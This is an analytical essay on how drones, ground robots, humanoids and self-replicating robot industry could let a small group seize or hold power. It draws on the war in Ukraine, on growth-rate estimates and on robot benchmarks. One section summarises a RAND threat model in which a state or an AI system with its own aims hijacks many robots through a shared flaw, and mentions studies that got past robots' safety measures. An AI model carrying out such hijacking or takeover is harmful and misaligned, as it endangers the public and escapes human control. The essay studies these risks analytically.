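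These differences matter to a would-be dictator. A drone that software guides only for the last 500 metres still needs a pilot to pick the victim, but one that finds its own targets needs only someone to launch it, and that person may not know whom it will attack. Ukrainian rules require a person to verify the target, whereas Russian officials stress the ability to limit a weapon or switch it off. Under the Russian approach, one commander could in principle approve a type of target for thousands of drones at once.

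### Ground robots that carry supplies and hold positions

Ukraine also uses unmanned ground vehicles, mostly remote-controlled machines on wheels or tracks. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so better record-keeping may explain some of the rise. But the fleet has clearly grown too. By July the defence ministry had ordered more than 22,000 of the vehicles in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

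Russia also has many ground robots. Ukraine says its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026).

The vast majority of Ukraine's robot missions deliver supplies. Other robots evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fire weapons, usually with a person in control. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters journalists watched operators in a command centre fire a ground robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Software is starting to take over the driving. In UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers described a robot that covered nearly 20 kilometres without an operator, though they had scanned the whole route beforehand.

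*Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a ground robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position with no soldiers in it for 45 days in late 2025. The robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, so people must have serviced it about 22 times.

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time, and that Russian soldiers had surrendered. He didn't give the location. A Ukrainian military analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) thought it was probably a small, secondary position, but expected larger ones to be captured this way later.

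A much bigger attempt may have failed that autumn. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) reports Russian claims that 28 ground robots attacked near the town of Lyman and that Russian drones repelled them. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. Defence24 says that using so many robots at once makes communication and coordination harder, since each operator sees the ground from a low camera and relies on a reconnaissance drone for the wider view.

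Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants ground robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Its operators told Reuters that the robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can. This is an important limit on their use in a coup, because most of the places to be seized would be buildings.

### Humanoid and four-legged robots

Humanoids might eventually do better indoors. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in the Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, notes that stairwells, ladders and basements are built for human bodies, which could give humanoids an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots.

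In the best-known test so far, Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent Ukraine only two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids in early 2026 for reconnaissance and carrying supplies. They could lift only 20 kilograms, had short battery life and were not waterproof. The trials showed that such robots also need stronger joints and to be able to get up after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The company says its next model will carry 91 kilograms and can learn some tasks from only 60 demonstrations.

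Neither robot in Ukraine had a combat role, but Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front* reports that the company's co-founder Mike LeBlanc wants the Phantom to use any weapon a person can, and that he says he is in close contact with the US Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that the robots might use weapons from 2027. The company supports leaving the final decision on force to a person, though its chief executive has also said the robots will need to decide entirely by themselves in some urgent situations.

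Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but human pilots still choose most of the targets and infantry still clear the trenches. LeBlanc, who has robots to sell, left out these pilots and soldiers when he came back from Ukraine and described a war in which robots are the main fighters and people only support them.

A humanoid army is also a long way off commercially. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* puts the expected lease at about $100,000 a year per robot, enough to buy 200 drones at $500 each. The manufacturer hoped to build up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, but in late October 2026 it ran short of cash and paid its staff late.

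Four-legged robots have been around for longer. In 2024 China's army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an exercise with Cambodia. New York's police gave up a leased robot dog in 2021 after public criticism, then bought two in 2023 for dangerous situations such as hostage-takings. In 2016 police in Dallas used a much simpler machine, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers.

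### Machines that someone else could seize

An attacker might not need to buy any machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers what could happen if someone used AGI to take control of other people's robots. The paper counts cars, delivery vehicles and drones as robots, so millions of possible targets already exist. It compares a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because the robot is already inside the home or workplace it attacks.

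| Attacker | Threats and smaller attacks | Worst attack considered |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking, extortion and occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties |
| Organised group | Threats against rival groups and a series of assaults | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Hostile state | Threats against leaders and their families, and a continuing campaign of violence | A general war fought by people, AI and robots |

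At the top of this scale, a state or an AI system with its own aims might exploit one flaw shared by many robots and attack in many places at once. An attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, for example, could disrupt a third of US container shipping. Recovery might be slow, because people would stop trusting their robots, and robots might already have replaced many of the workers who know how to make repairs.

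Vermeer and colleagues argue that general-purpose robots make hijacking more dangerous. A hacked humanoid could do much of the harm a violent person could, far more than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. They therefore favour giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. Their argument weakens the claim that general-purpose robots are the wrong focus, since hijacking would be most dangerous once such robots were common.

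Unitree's robots aren't the only ones with security flaws. Alt and colleagues cite many published studies of weaknesses in intelligent robots, including real-world trials in which researchers got past the robots' safety measures. Most of this research is about failed tasks or immediate injuries, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone could control thousands of different machines for long enough to seize a country.

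That would be much harder than causing a disaster. Hijacked household robots need charging, and their owners would lock them out, unplug them or smash them. A large fleet would still be slow to disarm. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down such a fleet may mean sending people to many homes, hospitals and warehouses. Hijacking therefore looks most useful to a usurper in the first hours, when it could create confusion or keep soldiers busy.

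The RAND paper leaves out robot forces that a hostile country builds for its own wars, and the attackers it describes mostly want to frighten people or destroy things. It is good evidence that insecure robots are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they would let a few people rule.

### What drones could do for a ruler

Drones mostly watch and destroy. They don't build houses, repair power lines, make arrests or staff a factory, so a ruler with a drone army would still need workers, including the ones who make the drones.

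But a ruler may not need to replace workers to control them. If drones could find and kill the leaders of a strike, the others might go back to work. The threat has limits, because the ruler would still need dockworkers to unload ships, and frightened people can work slowly or badly. Even so, it would make resistance more dangerous and require far fewer machines than replacing the whole workforce.

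The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how surveillance and force work together. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman, says commanders can follow Russian movements on screens and Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of men to a few. A government could perhaps make it just as dangerous for its opponents to gather. But a city is harder to control than a front line, because supporters, opponents and bystanders live on the same streets. Police also have to search homes and detain people alive, which an exploding drone can't do.

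Soldiers have already surrendered to ground robots, so armed machines can capture people who want to give up, but somebody still has to guard the prisoners afterwards.

### Do cheap weapons spread power or concentrate it?

Drones have helped a weaker country resist a stronger one. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes Ukrainian sectors where at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, with machines doing much of the work. Kirichenko reports that Ukrainian naval drones have sunk or damaged more than a dozen warships and forced Russia to withdraw the rest of its Black Sea Fleet from occupied Crimea. Groups much weaker than Ukraine can also use drones, and Alt and colleagues mention the use of civilian drones for terrorism.

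If a few thousand dollars buys weapons that can threaten a tank or a minister, a ruler with a drone army should worry about rebels with drones of their own. Cheap drones might then make a country harder to govern without helping anyone seize it.

But Ukraine is a poor model for a small rebel group. More than 50 countries support Ukraine, and it asked for $60 billion in military aid and investment for 2026. A rebel group might be able to buy a hundred drones and carry out one terrible attack, but it could not replace thousands of lost drones every day. Even between states, the weaker side's advantage may not last. The Russian military expert Yury Fedorov told The Moscow Times that Russia would probably try to copy Ukraine's systems and was good at mass production, though this would take time.

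Drones have also made the Ukrainian government less dependent on willing soldiers. According to Livingstone, roughly 200,000 troops were absent without leave in January 2026 and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation, and machines have filled many of the gaps. This greatly benefits a country defending itself against invasion, but a dictator fighting an unpopular war could also use drones to replace unwilling soldiers, and would then have less reason to offer conscripts anything in return for serving.

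Machines are still far from replacing soldiers entirely. Ukraine needs so many drone operators that it has begun to certify schools to train them. But machines don't have to replace every soldier to weaken soldiers' power to refuse orders. If one loyal pilot can do the work of several reluctant infantrymen, a ruler can fight without those infantrymen.

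## How fast robots could build more robots

A ruler can buy armed drones today, but a group that wants to grow its own workforce and army from a small start has to wait for its robots to build more robots. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while most estimates of the doubling time in a fully automated economy are about a year. A plot would take decades if robots doubled every six years, but if they doubled every year, a government might have only a few years to notice it.

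### Why one robot cannot copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. It would pick up parts, check each one against its instructions, join the right ones into a second machine, and then copy the instructions into it. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA study, points out that this kind of copying becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. For example, a robot that only had to push a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot would count as reproducing.

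Real robots need parts that other factories must make first. A humanoid's joints need motors and speed reducers, which factories cut from steel with machine tools. Its chips come from some of the most complicated plants in the world. Mines, refineries and power stations supply all of these factories. For robots to keep doubling without outside help, this whole supply chain has to double too. Forethought therefore expects a large set of factories to replicate together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

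### How much of itself a system can make

Engineers call the share of its own needs that a system can supply its "closure." The NASA study considered closure for an automated factory on the Moon. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components a year from lunar soil. After a year of setting up, it would double every year, reaching 512 times its original size by its tenth working year.

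Complete closure requires the right materials and the ability to shape them (matter closure), enough power (energy closure), and the ability to control all the work (information closure). Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies in which proposed space factories could make 90–96% of what they needed. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. These were light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

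The last few per cent of closure are much harder to reach than the rest. A machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may require yet more machines. The NASA team calculated that its factory designs could reach 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory, but that full closure would take ten to a thousand times more soil. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

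An owner whose factory made 95% of each robot by weight would still depend on suppliers for the rest, but light parts are easy to store. If each robot weighs 80 kilograms, the bought parts for a million robots would weigh 4,000 tonnes and fit in a large warehouse. A company could build up this stock before anyone thought of cutting off its supply, although chips bought this year might not suit the robots it designs in five years.

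Human-directed replication has incomplete information closure, since people supply the control. Freitas and Zachary (1981) saw no obstacle to this. People could operate the lunar factory remotely from Earth, or live in it and help it reproduce. They also describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc announced in 1980, where robots would make other robots. It would still need supervisory staff, but only 100. Within five years, Fanuc expected to raise the plant's yearly output from $70 million to $300 million while only doubling the staff.

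### Two quick estimates

Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

One compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought's text has "billion" in both places, which must be a misprint. The *Economic Report of the President* (2025) puts manufacturing output at about $2.1 trillion for 2015, and NIST, the US standards agency, puts it at $2.9 trillion for 2024.) If all this output consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need

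5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much equipment as they started with. If each new machine went to work at once, growth would compound and the doubling would take about 1.4 years.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of production is human labour, which the calculation leaves out. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought guesses that very capable AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is roughly a year or less.

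The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it works around the clock (three times the hours) and AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves (twice the output). Such a robot would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

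Doubling in five months is too optimistic, partly because today's robot makers spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. A fleet that doubled every year would need to pay for a new factory in one year, making the factory's part of each robot's cost ten times higher. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks. For these reasons, Forethought raises its estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. Its appendix concludes with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

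The payback method is also weak because a robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if one is for sale, and wages would fall if robots became plentiful. Comparing output with equipment is more reliable, but it counts only manufacturers, not the mines and power stations that supply them.

### What every industry needs from every other

Binder includes the whole chain in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. A balance for 398 industries then gives the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it put all its output into growth:

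x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A·x is what the industries use up, such as the steel that goes into cars, and D·x is what replaces worn-out equipment. B·x is the stock of buildings and machines that the industries need, so to grow at rate g they must add g·B·x each year.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that for every $1 of yearly output, a single industry uses up 50 cents of its own products, spends 5 cents replacing worn-out machines, and needs 75 cents' worth of machines. It has 45 cents left for expansion, so it can grow by 45 ÷ 75, or 60% a year. Continuous growth at that rate doubles output in 0.69 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

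The real tables give a similar result. With free labour and factories working their current hours, the American economy could double in 1.1 years if it made only what it needed to expand. Longer hours shorten the doubling time, and other realistic costs lengthen it. Each row in the table below adds a cost to those in the rows above.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with wartime shifts | Doubling time if factories never stop |
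|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers that replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays of about one month for equipment and six for buildings | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

How fast the economy can double depends mainly on how long it takes to produce buildings, metal and machine tools, and very little on the robots themselves. In the fastest-growing economy, robot making is 1.4% of output, while construction is about 20% and machinery 17%. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in about two years at current hours.

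These figures assume today's production methods, which companies designed around human workers and their wages. Binder expects automated factories to change these methods and grow much faster. They wouldn't need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the money could double in a year. They could also return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which becomes an advantage once robots make labour cheap. Binder's central estimate with these changes is a doubling every four to eight months, without any new inventions. That range is less certain than the one-year figure because it depends on guesses about how far companies could cut back on machinery.

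### Why the whole economy would take longer

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start growing at its maximum rate. Binder illustrates the problem with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of national output as investment. After t years, its stock of machines and buildings is

K(t) = (f·Y ÷ g) × (e^(g·t) − 1)

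where Y is the existing economy's yearly output, f is the share invested and g is the automated sector's own growth rate. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about 12 years. Investing 130 times less only multiplies the wait by about two and a half, because the sector soon supplies most of its own growth.

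This is one of the more worrying results for power concentration because the largest technology companies could afford a tenth of a percent of American output, which is about $30 billion a year. In the model, one of them could build an industry as large as the rest of the economy within 12 years. But the model starts from full automation and doesn't include governments intervening or suppliers refusing to sell.

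A more detailed version covers 71 industries and holds consumption at its present level. Electricity is the slowest important industry to grow, because power stations are expensive and already form a large part of the economy. It doubles in about four years and again about two years later. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at most, because much of what the country owns is occupied housing.

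### What manufacturers could do with today's industry

Existing factories might offer a faster start. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates what car plants could produce if their owners converted them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, the plants could make

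135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without the car plants, an industry that began with 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output annually would need 17 years to reach a billion.

But weight is a poor measure of how hard a robot is to make. A reader of Todd's estimate objected that factories usually run short of parts before they run out of floor space, and that a robot's joints must be made much more precisely than a car. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

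Denain and Rivière (2026) examined the supply of robot parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a paper for the research group Epoch AI. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision speed reducers, of which a humanoid typically needs 20 to 40. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Todd's billion robots would need about 2,000 times the world's current annual output of these reducers. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

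They also measured how quickly robot production is growing. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and yearly output had been doubling every six months. Output of four-legged robots, at 81,000, doubled every ten months. Output of robotic arms, at 570,000, doubled only about every eight years, even though arms already help make other robots. The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because production started near zero and most buyers wanted the machines for research or publicity.

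Factories can expand faster in wartime, when money hardly matters. American tank production was growing 2.6-fold a year before demand surged in the Second World War, and 4.5-fold a year after the surge. Across comparable cases, surges in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière calculate that with a similar surge in demand for robots, output of established types such as arms and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

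The time needed to set up factories would delay the start of a boom. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but comparable plants outside China usually take two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume human engineers and workers throughout, with no robots building robots.

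Robots would save little time on final assembly. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory meant to produce 10,000 humanoids a year, and Denain and Rivière treat 6,000 as more realistic. At 6,000 a year, the factory would produce one robot per worker per month. If robots replaced these workers one for one, a group with unlimited parts and floor space could double its fleet every month. But that growth would require a large supply of parts. A million humanoids would need about six million reducers of one common type, which is two years of current world production.

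A group that assembles robots from parts it buys can grow quickly, while one that also makes the parts is limited to the much slower pace of heavy industry.

### From 20,000 robots to a million

Suppose someone starts with 20,000 general-purpose robots, slightly more than the number of humanoids the world made in 2025, and wants a million. The fleet has to become 50 times as large, which takes about 5.6 doublings.

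| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 34 years |
| 2 years | Past booms in solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 11 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's and Binder's estimates for full automation | 5.6 years |
| 6 months | Binder's faster production methods | 2.8 years |

The size of the initial fleet matters less than one might expect. A group that started with 200 robots instead of 20,000 would need 6.6 more doublings to reach a million. At one doubling a year, it would get there after about 12 years instead of 5.6. This delay favours large companies, which can start with more robots, but it doesn't rule out a patient newcomer.

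Doublings might also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought expects, based on cost trends in other industries, that robot numbers will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate took three doublings to double, and the first few took a year each, the fleet would reach a million after about 4.3 years. Growth would be slower if robots wore out quickly. Todd supposes that a robot working day and night lasts three years. A fleet that built half its own number each year but lost a third to wear would grow by only a sixth a year, and would take more than four years to double.

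### When people have to direct the work

The one-year estimates assume AI that can also plan and manage production, which these robots lack. Forethought's comparison of output with equipment gives a doubling time of about two years before adding the benefit of superb AI management, and industries run by people have doubled about that fast during booms. So two years is a more sensible guess for how long the robots and their whole supply chain would take to double under human direction. At that rate, the fleet would grow from 20,000 to a million in about 11 years, or longer if the group couldn't find enough engineers.

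Binder argues that a few jobs only people can do wouldn't hold up growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed by machines from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about a whole country, where millions of people would be looking for work, but it applies less well to a group that wants to act alone, because the group would have to recruit and train those people and keep them loyal. If one person could supervise 20 robots, for example, a group with a million robots would need 50,000 supervisors.

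Even if robots do the digging and welding, the work left to people also slows the building of new plants. Engineers have to choose a site, design the production line, negotiate contracts with suppliers and find out why the first gearboxes are faulty. AI at or near human level could help with much of this. But when Forethought assumes that AI would make factories two to four times as productive, it means "superhumanly smart" systems, so a group without them shouldn't count on that gain.

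A fleet could still double faster than every two years while it was small and parts were plentiful, as humanoid production does now. Growth would slow once the group had used up its suppliers' spare capacity and needed new factories for parts.

### Would robots build robots at all?

In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoids are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production, where simple machines that each repeat one motion already do most of the work. He therefore thinks the usual picture of humanoids building humanoids is wrong.

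Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A manufacturer could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. General-purpose robots would still be useful for assembling one-off machines, including the production line itself, but this is a small part of the work. Drexler thinks rapid growth depends mainly on AI that can design specialised machinery, rather than AI that can control robots.

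The numbers in the example are assumptions, but car and phone factories do largely work this way. Binder would partly agree, since he treats humanoids as a conservative stand-in for whatever machines prove most efficient. If Drexler is right, production could grow even faster than humanoid-based estimates suggest, but only for someone with excellent AI designers or many human designers. A group that mainly had robots with a manual worker's practical sense would gain less.

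Specialised lines would also make it harder to switch a factory to making weapons at the last moment. A thousand single-motion devices that make gearboxes can't start making drones when given a new instruction. An owner who wanted that option would have to keep more general-purpose robots than is efficient, and so would grow more slowly.

### Materials and energy

Critics of very fast growth often point to limited resources, and the series estimates how much some of these would slow it. Binder finds that metals would have only a slight effect. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per ton as companies dug into poorer ores, but mining is a small industry. Oil is a more serious limit, because producing enough machinery for an economy four times the present size would use up most of what remains. The economy would then have to switch to electricity.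 With nuclear power or with solar panels and batteries, it would double about every 17 or 18 months instead of every 11.

The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't keep factories running through the night. Binder accepts this and agrees that larger batteries could be expensive. Other readers of the series suspect that advanced chip plants would be the main obstacle, since they take years to build and depend on a few suppliers. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he has not studied the chip industry in detail.

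These limits apply to an economy that keeps doubling, and a robot army is tiny by comparison. A million 80-kilogram robots weigh about as much as 53,000 cars, which the world's car makers produce in a few hours. If each robot drew one kilowatt, the fleet would use about the output of one large nuclear reactor. So a shortage of copper or oil wouldn't stop anyone from building a million robots, although a shortage of reducers or chips might.

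*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises a different objection, that each new improvement takes more effort than the last. It cites a finding that the productivity of American research halved every 13 years. This is a reason to doubt that doublings would keep getting faster, but it has little bearing on the one-year estimate, which requires no new technology beyond the automation itself.

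The analyst Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the calculations show rapid growth is possible but are very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, since we can use input-output tables to work out how much steel a new factory needs, but not whether a town will allow someone to build it.

### What to measure

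Better data could narrow the range considerably, and robot makers already have much of it. A full list of a robot's parts, with the number of companies able to make each one, would show how close its manufacturer is to closure and which suppliers could halt production. Sales figures would show how many robots are used in factories that make robots, machine tools or reducers. That number is probably very low for humanoids now.

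It would be especially useful to know how many human hours go into each finished robot, counting engineers as well as assembly workers and including work done at parts makers. If that number fell by half every year, human direction would soon stop being much of a limit. If robots replaced the assembly workers but engineers' hours per robot stayed the same, fleets could grow only about as fast as companies could hire engineers.

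The most direct test would be to time a robot-staffed factory as it built and equipped a second one that could do the same. The company would need to record every part it bought and every hour people worked. It would then need to repeat the test with the second factory, because a first attempt can rely on spare parts and borrowed experts. If the second factory built a third within a year with little outside help, the one-year estimates would deserve much more weight.

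## How close robots are to replacing human workers

Robots must be able to staff one factory before that factory can build another. In late 2026 they can do many of the separate tasks, including some that no AI model could do a few months earlier. But they are still too slow and make too many mistakes for most factories to rely on them.

### Picking parts at Mercedes-Benz

The best factory result so far comes from the AI lab Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the lab's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. Humanoids running it worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). They picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding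 96% of the time. Conventional robot arms have long struggled with this kind of job because the parts lie differently each time.

A 96% success rate means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. Binder thinks a factory could tolerate one failure in 1,000 if the AI noticed and corrected it, but that would require cutting failures by a factor of 40. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada, who leads the lab's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs. A robot that has to specialise before it becomes reliable can't quickly switch from packing brackets to assembling drones.

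DeepMind calls the trial a pilot and has given the model only to its partners. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the humanoids, said the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. If that holds for other jobs, adapting the models to each one may not take long.

Results from the previous model show that a robot's success depends heavily on the task. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper half. The robot picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time but from the floor only 46% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36%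 of attempts to screw one in. DeepMind says the new model's success rates are 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. Even if the rate for screwing in bulbs doubled, the robot would still fail 28% of the time.

### Language models at the controls

For several years engineers used language models mainly to plan a robot's work, while a dedicated controller moved its limbs. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that could specify exactly where a robot's gripper should move. It briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found that researchers disagreed about what this meant. One thought a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Another thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes, since it paused for seconds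 before each movement, and it was far too large to run on board a robot.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran a more systematic test in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It put nine language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

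OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it. The conveyor task is the closest of the ten to assembly-line work. But the nine models got only five dishes into the rack in a combined 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

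Most of the models' trouble was with grasping. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A separate controller also kept the robot balanced for them. Anthropic's own experiments had a similar result. Language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

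Tests on physical robots show fast improvement from a low level. The robotics company XDOF gives language models control of two-armed robots and has them attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

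Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index. For two years, the leading model's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, those odds have doubled about every five weeks. But the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. A worker paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half hour.

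Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the leading model will finish about nine in ten of those tasks, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. The estimate of the recent pace is based on less than three months of results, and much of the rise came from two models released eight days apart, so it would be rash to assume that pace will last a year.

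Some of the slowness is easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, typically in four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164 to $13. Isola expects engineers to overcome the delays and the doubts about reliability, and this experiment supports him on the delays.

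### Who uses the robots

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These totals are uncertain, because counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, but also one of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. On any of these counts, makers shipped more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

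Shops and theme parks drove most of the growth in humanoid shipments, but a few humanoids work in industry. AgiBot's robots load machines and assemble parts at companies including the electronics maker Longcheer, and UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its factory model in 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, the research firm that collected the figures, expects clearer growth in industrial use in the first half of 2027, at logistics firms and at companies that supply electronics makers and car makers.

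General-purpose robots probably do very little of the work of building robots. Older robot arms and automatic machine tools make many of the parts, but Epoch AI points out that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or have a human operator. Final assembly still takes many people, as Agility's plans for its humanoid factory show. Global Times reported that AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, and a company with that many could try them on its own assembly line before asking customers to trust them. Replacing most of its assemblers would be much better evidence that humanoids can do human jobs than another order from a theme park.

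Price is no longer the main obstacle to replacing human workers with robots. Unitree lists its cheapest G1 humanoid at $13,500, and the American company 1X sells a household humanoid, NEO, for $20,000. But even at these prices, a robot isn't worth buying if it spends half the day charging or breaks down every week.

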